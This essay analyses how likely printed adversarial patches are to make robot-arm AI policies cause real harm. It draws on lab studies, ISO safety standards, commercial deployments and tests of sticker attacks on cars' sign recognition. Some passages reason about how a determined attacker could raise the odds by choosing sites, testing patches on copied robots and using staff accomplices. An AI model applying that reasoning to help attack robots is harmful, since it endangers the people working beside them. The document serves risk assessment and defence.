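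To find out how well simulated attack rates predict real ones, researchers would have to print both strong and weak patches and test each on the same arm. Too few trials per patch would make the simulator look less accurate than it is. If the patches' true success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, running 15 trials each would add chance errors of about 13 points, and even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of only about 0.76 with the real results. With 50 trials each, the correlation could reach 0.90. Testing ten patches would then take 500 attempts, or a little over eight hours at a minute each, and a matching set of control patches would take just as long.

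## From a laboratory arm to a robot in use

Suppose someone takes a printed patch to a randomly chosen site where a robot arm works. Five conditions must hold before the patch injures anyone or damages anything:

1. The site uses a policy that is vulnerable to this patch.
2. The attacker can place the patch where the robot's camera sees it.
3. The patch stays there unnoticed until the robot does the task.
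4. The patch changes the robot's movements.
5. The changed movements get past the robot's safety limits and do harm.

Tests on laboratory arms mostly measure the fourth condition. The researchers arrange the first three themselves by choosing the policy, placing the patch and leaving it there.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented, and nobody has measured most of the real ones.

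| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Patch placed in view | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Patch stays unnoticed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Movements change | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Movements get past the limits and do harm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All five | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 20 |

Each of the five probabilities could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so the highest possible product is about 1,000 times the lowest. But the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, and the range for the product narrows to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 130.

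Better laboratory tests would reduce this uncertainty only a little. Even if a perfect experiment showed that the fourth probability was 0.5, the range would still run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 39.

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If people estimate them separately, they can miss the connections between them. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes this criticism of a similar formula for terrorist attacks.

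Ignoring such connections can make the risk look too low. Suppose half of all sites are open to visitors and half are fenced off. An attacker can place a patch at 90% of the open sites and 10% of the fenced ones, and the changed movements do harm 30% of the time at open sites and 2% at fenced ones. Multiplying the two averages, 50% and 16%, gives a risk of 8%. The correct figure is 13.6%, the average of 27% at open sites (90% × 30%) and 0.2% at fenced ones (10% × 2%).

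Multiplying the averages can also overstate how often a sheet does both. A small sheet might stay unnoticed 90% of the time but change the movements only 20% of the time, while for a large sheet the two figures are reversed. Both averages are then 55%, which multiply to about 30%, but the true figure for either size is 18%.

### Failed tasks and harm

Most patch studies measure failed tasks. Liu and colleagues count completed tasks, and Lu and colleagues give increased task loss and deviation in the robot's actions as examples of what an attack tries to maximise. The LIBERO tests in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* cap each attempt at 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite. An arm that stands still until the cap and an arm that sweeps a bowl onto the floor both count as failures.

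Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, argue that a stalled robot or a failed task may not be a safety problem at all. They define three levels of violation, based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for people and robots that work together:

- **Critical:** the robot brings a dangerous tool, such as a knife, too close to a person.
- **Dangerous:** the arm or its load moves too fast near a person, or the gripper releases something too early, such as a cup of hot tea.
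- **Risky:** the robot hits something it shouldn't touch, with no person nearby.

Their attack alters the camera images in software, so it doesn't test printed patches. But the results show that task failure and danger are only loosely connected, so a failure rate can overstate or understate the danger. When a policy called ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack reduced task success to zero but caused a safety violation in only 20% of runs. When another policy, Baku, had to put an apple on a plate, task success fell by only 20%, but 70% of runs broke a safety rule.

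Huang and colleagues also tested a UR3 arm whose task was to cut an apple with a knife. They altered recorded camera images, computed the resulting commands and replayed them on the arm. In four of ten trials, the knife pointed towards a nearby person and approached them. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. During the replay, the policy also received no new images that it could have used to correct the movement.

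The tests with printed patches recorded milder outcomes:

| Test | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| UADA on the UR10e | Failed tasks and moved erratically |
| Opening-frames attack on the ROKAE arm | Handled objects wrongly or left tasks unfinished |
| TRACO on the SO-101 | Picked up a watch instead of a toy bee |
| DURA on a Franka arm | Stopped, or moved forward by mistake |
| TRAP on a Franka arm | Picked up a knife instead of a carrot |

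*TRAP* comes closest to a dangerous outcome. Besides the 15 trials with the smaller patch, it reports 50 trials with each of two tablecloth patches. The robot picked up the knife in 19 trials with the first and 17 with the second, which a small neural network generated to look smoother and more natural. The paper's motivating example is a robot that hands a knife to a person, but the trials tested only whether the robot picked it up. Handing over the wrong object can cause harm without a collision, although the person receiving it has a chance to notice.

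None of these tests appears to have measured contact forces. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows how simulated tests could do so. It scores safety separately from task success, and one of its limits is 200 newtons of contact force between the arm and furniture, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. Its severity score reaches the maximum at 400 newtons. Testing a patch and a control patch on such a benchmark would show whether the optimised colours make the arm more dangerous or only less useful.

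### What the safety limits would stop

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper and the surroundings. Part 2 now also contains most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066.

The standard covers several kinds of limit that work regardless of what the policy commands. The examples below follow from how each limit works and assume the installer has set it correctly. Not every robot has all four.

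| Limit | Could stop | Would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A sudden fast swing | A slow push that tips a glass off a table |
| Area of movement | A reach beyond the permitted area | Any wrong movement inside it |
| Separation from people | Fast movement near a person | Damage to objects when nobody is near |
| Force | A hard blow or crushing | A light touch with a blade, or a dropped cup |

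Separation monitoring uses sensors to track how close people are, and slows or stops the arm when they come too near. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second, and the system needs half a second to detect the person and stop the arm, the gap can close by up to 1.05 metres in that time. The system therefore has to react before the person is that close. A patch made to fool the policy's camera should have no effect on a safety system that uses a laser scanner or a light curtain, but a system that relies on a neural network and an ordinary camera might be vulnerable to a patch designed to attack it.

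Force limits allow contact but keep it gentle, which works much better for a padded gripper than for a knife. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 0.5 megapascals when spread over a square centimetre, but 50 megapascals on a square millimetre of blade. Huang and colleagues therefore treat keeping dangerous tools away from people as the strictest requirement.

None of these limits covers whether the robot has picked up the right object. The 2025 revision avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a robot can be validated as safe to work alongside people only in a particular application. An installer's assessment of an arm handling carrots doesn't cover the same arm handling knives. A patch like the one in *TRAP* can therefore make the robot operate outside the conditions the installer checked, even while it stays within every limit on speed and force.

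The standard also leaves out many places where people might meet a robot. Part 1 is for workplaces that exclude the public. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach, and doesn't cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform. It covers misuse that an installer could reasonably foresee, but it is debatable whether that includes an adversarial patch. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, but measures against unauthorised access to the robot's software would not stop someone from placing a printed patch on a table.

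*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that under these standards, a VLA can't control a factory arm without certified safety mechanisms around it. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on robots, notes that the standards were developed for traditional automation but says their principles still apply. Attackers who want to halt production may succeed even if a safety limit works perfectly.

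### Where these policies are working

Robots controlled by VLAs already do paid work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) described two customers that use its π0.6 model. Weave's robots fold laundry at a working laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. Ultra said it was expanding towards hundreds of deployments.

People still help both companies' robots. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck might notice a strange sheet on the table. They might also assume the robot made an ordinary mistake, correct it and leave the sheet in place.

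An attacker could get into the laundromat more easily than the warehouse. Customers walk through the laundromat, and if they can reach the robot, it probably falls outside ISO 10218. A warehouse usually keeps the public out, but thousands of packages pass in front of the camera, and an outsider could have printed a pattern on one of them. It is unknown whether such a pattern would work, because none of the published attacks described so far targeted π0.6, and both companies use versions adapted to their own tasks.

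As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a patch attack on a robot arm in commercial use. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't work, because few of these robots have been in use for long and a successful attack could look like an ordinary failure. A company that discovered one might not disclose it.

### Printed attacks on commercial cars

Millions of cars already read traffic signs, so they are a better test of how academic attacks perform against finished products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The study appeared at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2025.

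The three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, use stickers or patterns to stop a car from detecting a real sign. The researchers optimised each attack on two public object detectors and printed the results for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign, one recognised only stop signs and two recognised only speed-limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of attack, detector and car-sign pair three times each, driving at 5 mph in sunshine on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

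| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars displayed every unaltered sign, and 28 of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both on the same car's stop-sign detection. FTE had the best published results but failed on every car, while RP2 had the worst but worked in every run of one combination. The academic rates were therefore too high on average and poor predictors of which attack would work.

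The researchers re-created the attacks because no code was public. Their versions did about as well as the originals on the surrogates, or better, so the failures probably didn't result from poor copies.

The researchers identify the cars' memory as one possible cause. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work the whole time the sign is in view. If the sign is visible for five one-second periods and the attack has a 50% chance of hiding it in each, the car misses it completely only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once. With a 50% chance in each of the five periods, it succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of the time.

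When Ningfei Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate for hiding a stop sign fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. But memory doesn't explain why some cars resisted the attacks and another didn't, since the only car without memory of stop signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the car fooled by two of them had memory. The cars' detectors presumably differ in other ways that outsiders can't see.

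The study ran each combination only three times, so even an attack that never worked could have a true success rate of up to 71%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

Robot attacks also differ in how long they have to work. An untargeted patch may succeed by making the robot knock over a bottle once, while a targeted patch has to work until the robot finishes the attacker's task. A robot that remembered where it had last seen each object might resist brief deceptions, just as the cars' memory protects them from brief failures to detect a sign.

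### An attacker who can choose

The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a car, a sign and a pattern at random. A determined attacker could rent each car model, try all the patterns and use only one that worked. On the vulnerable car, that attacker would have hidden the stop sign every time. The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistently fooling a commercial car's recognition system with printed signs, without access to the system's internals.

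Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why fixed probabilities work badly against people who do research before they act. They give the example of an attacker who has one plan with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance. Without research, the attacker picks the first and succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker can find out in advance whether the first plan will work, and switches to the second when it won't, the chance of success rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. They add that an attacker who waits for good conditions will succeed more often per attempt than one who doesn't.

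An attacker can likewise look for a site whose robots use a policy with public weights, buy a similar arm and test patches on it at home. If the attacker can query the victim policy, they can improve the patch using only the policy's outputs, as Han and colleagues did. Moving Liu and colleagues' patch changes which object the robot mishandles, so an attacker could also choose the object whose fall would do the most damage.

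In the invented table at the start, an attacker who chooses the site could raise the first probability from 0.2 to nearly 1, and an accomplice on the staff could raise the second from 0.4 to 0.8. The middle estimate would then rise tenfold, from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 62. Choosing a site with weak safety limits would raise the estimate further.

Retrying helps too, but less than it first seems. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But if a policy resists a patch once, it will probably resist the same patch again, so the attempts are not independent. Each one also risks discovery. If staff have a 10% chance of finding the patch after every failed attempt, and finding it ends the attack, the overall chance of success is

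0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

however long the attacker is willing to continue. Most of the testing would therefore have to happen away from the site, on a copy of the robot that resembles the real one closely enough for the patch to carry over.

An attacker who can reach the table also has simpler options, such as covering the camera or unplugging the arm. A patch makes more sense if the attacker wants the failure to look like the robot's own mistake, or wants the robot to do something specific. The second aim requires a targeted patch, which transfers poorly even between closely related policies.
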